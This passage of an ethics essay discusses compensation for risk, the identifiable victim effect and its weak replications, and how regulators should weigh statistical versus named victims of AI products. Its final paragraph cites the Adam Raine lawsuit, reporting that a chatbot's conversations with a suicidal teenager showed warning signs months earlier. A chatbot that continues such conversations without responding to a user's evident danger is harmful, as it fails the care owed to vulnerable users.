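Compensation doesn't make every risk acceptable. Endörfer gives the example of someone who fires a partly loaded revolver at people's legs and pays anyone it wounds. The victims can object to the way this person treats them, however large the payment. Money also can't compensate someone who has died. If Jeb's accident were fatal, and nobody would suffer a comparable harm without air travel, Endörfer's view would forbid the flights. He accepts that this is demanding, and suggests that perhaps we should not route planes over people's homes or set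 speed limits that are almost certain to kill people. On this view, AI products that merely save time would have to meet a very high safety standard.

### Moral insight or bias?

Many people would save Ted rather than 800 unknown New Yorkers, or at least feel some pull towards him. Whether this supports the ex ante view depends partly on what causes the feeling. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the tendency to help known individuals more than statistical ones.

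Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment in 2007 in which people who had earned $5 for a survey could donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have reduced their sympathy for the girl.

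Later evidence is much weaker. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the results of earlier experiments and found only a very small average effect. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Even if the original result were reliable, it would not help contractualists much. Rokia's name and photograph make her easier to imagine, but they don't make her hunger worse or give her a stronger claim than another hungry child.

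In an earlier experiment, from 2003, Small and Loewenstein separated the effect of knowing who a victim is from the effect of the victim already having been chosen. Some participants kept a sum of money while others lost theirs, and those who kept it could give some to one of those who had lost. They gave more if the experimenters had already drawn the recipient's number than if the draw was still to come, though they learned nothing about the recipient in either case.

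This fits Steuwer's distinction between the dust cloud case, where one particular person is already doomed, and the roulette wheel case, where the victim has not yet been determined. The experiment suggests that other people feel the difference too, but it doesn't show that they should, since the recipient had lost just as much in either case.

The size of the group at risk may matter more. In 1997, Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein tested four possible explanations of the identifiable victim effect, including vividness and certainty. They found clear support for only one, that people care more about saving a large share of those in danger. This suggests that people would care more about saving a group of ten hospital patients who would all otherwise die than about saving ten victims among 100 million users.

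If the group is the people who actually face the risk, its size indicates how much danger each member is in. A preference for saving the ten patients then matches the ex ante view, since each of them faces certain death. But people can define the group arbitrarily. The same ten deaths may seem worse when described as ten among 1,000 users of a medical app than as ten among the 100 million people in the country. A regulator should therefore ask how much danger each person faced beforehand, and ignore how a news report describes the group.

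A named victim's case can also be useful evidence. Before Adam Raine's parents sued, a person reading about chatbot safety might have thought of suicidal users only as a percentage. His name gives him no stronger claim than an unnamed teenager in the same danger. But if the record of his conversations shows that the warning signs were visible months earlier, the company can no longer say that the next user in such danger is indistinguishable from its 800 million others.
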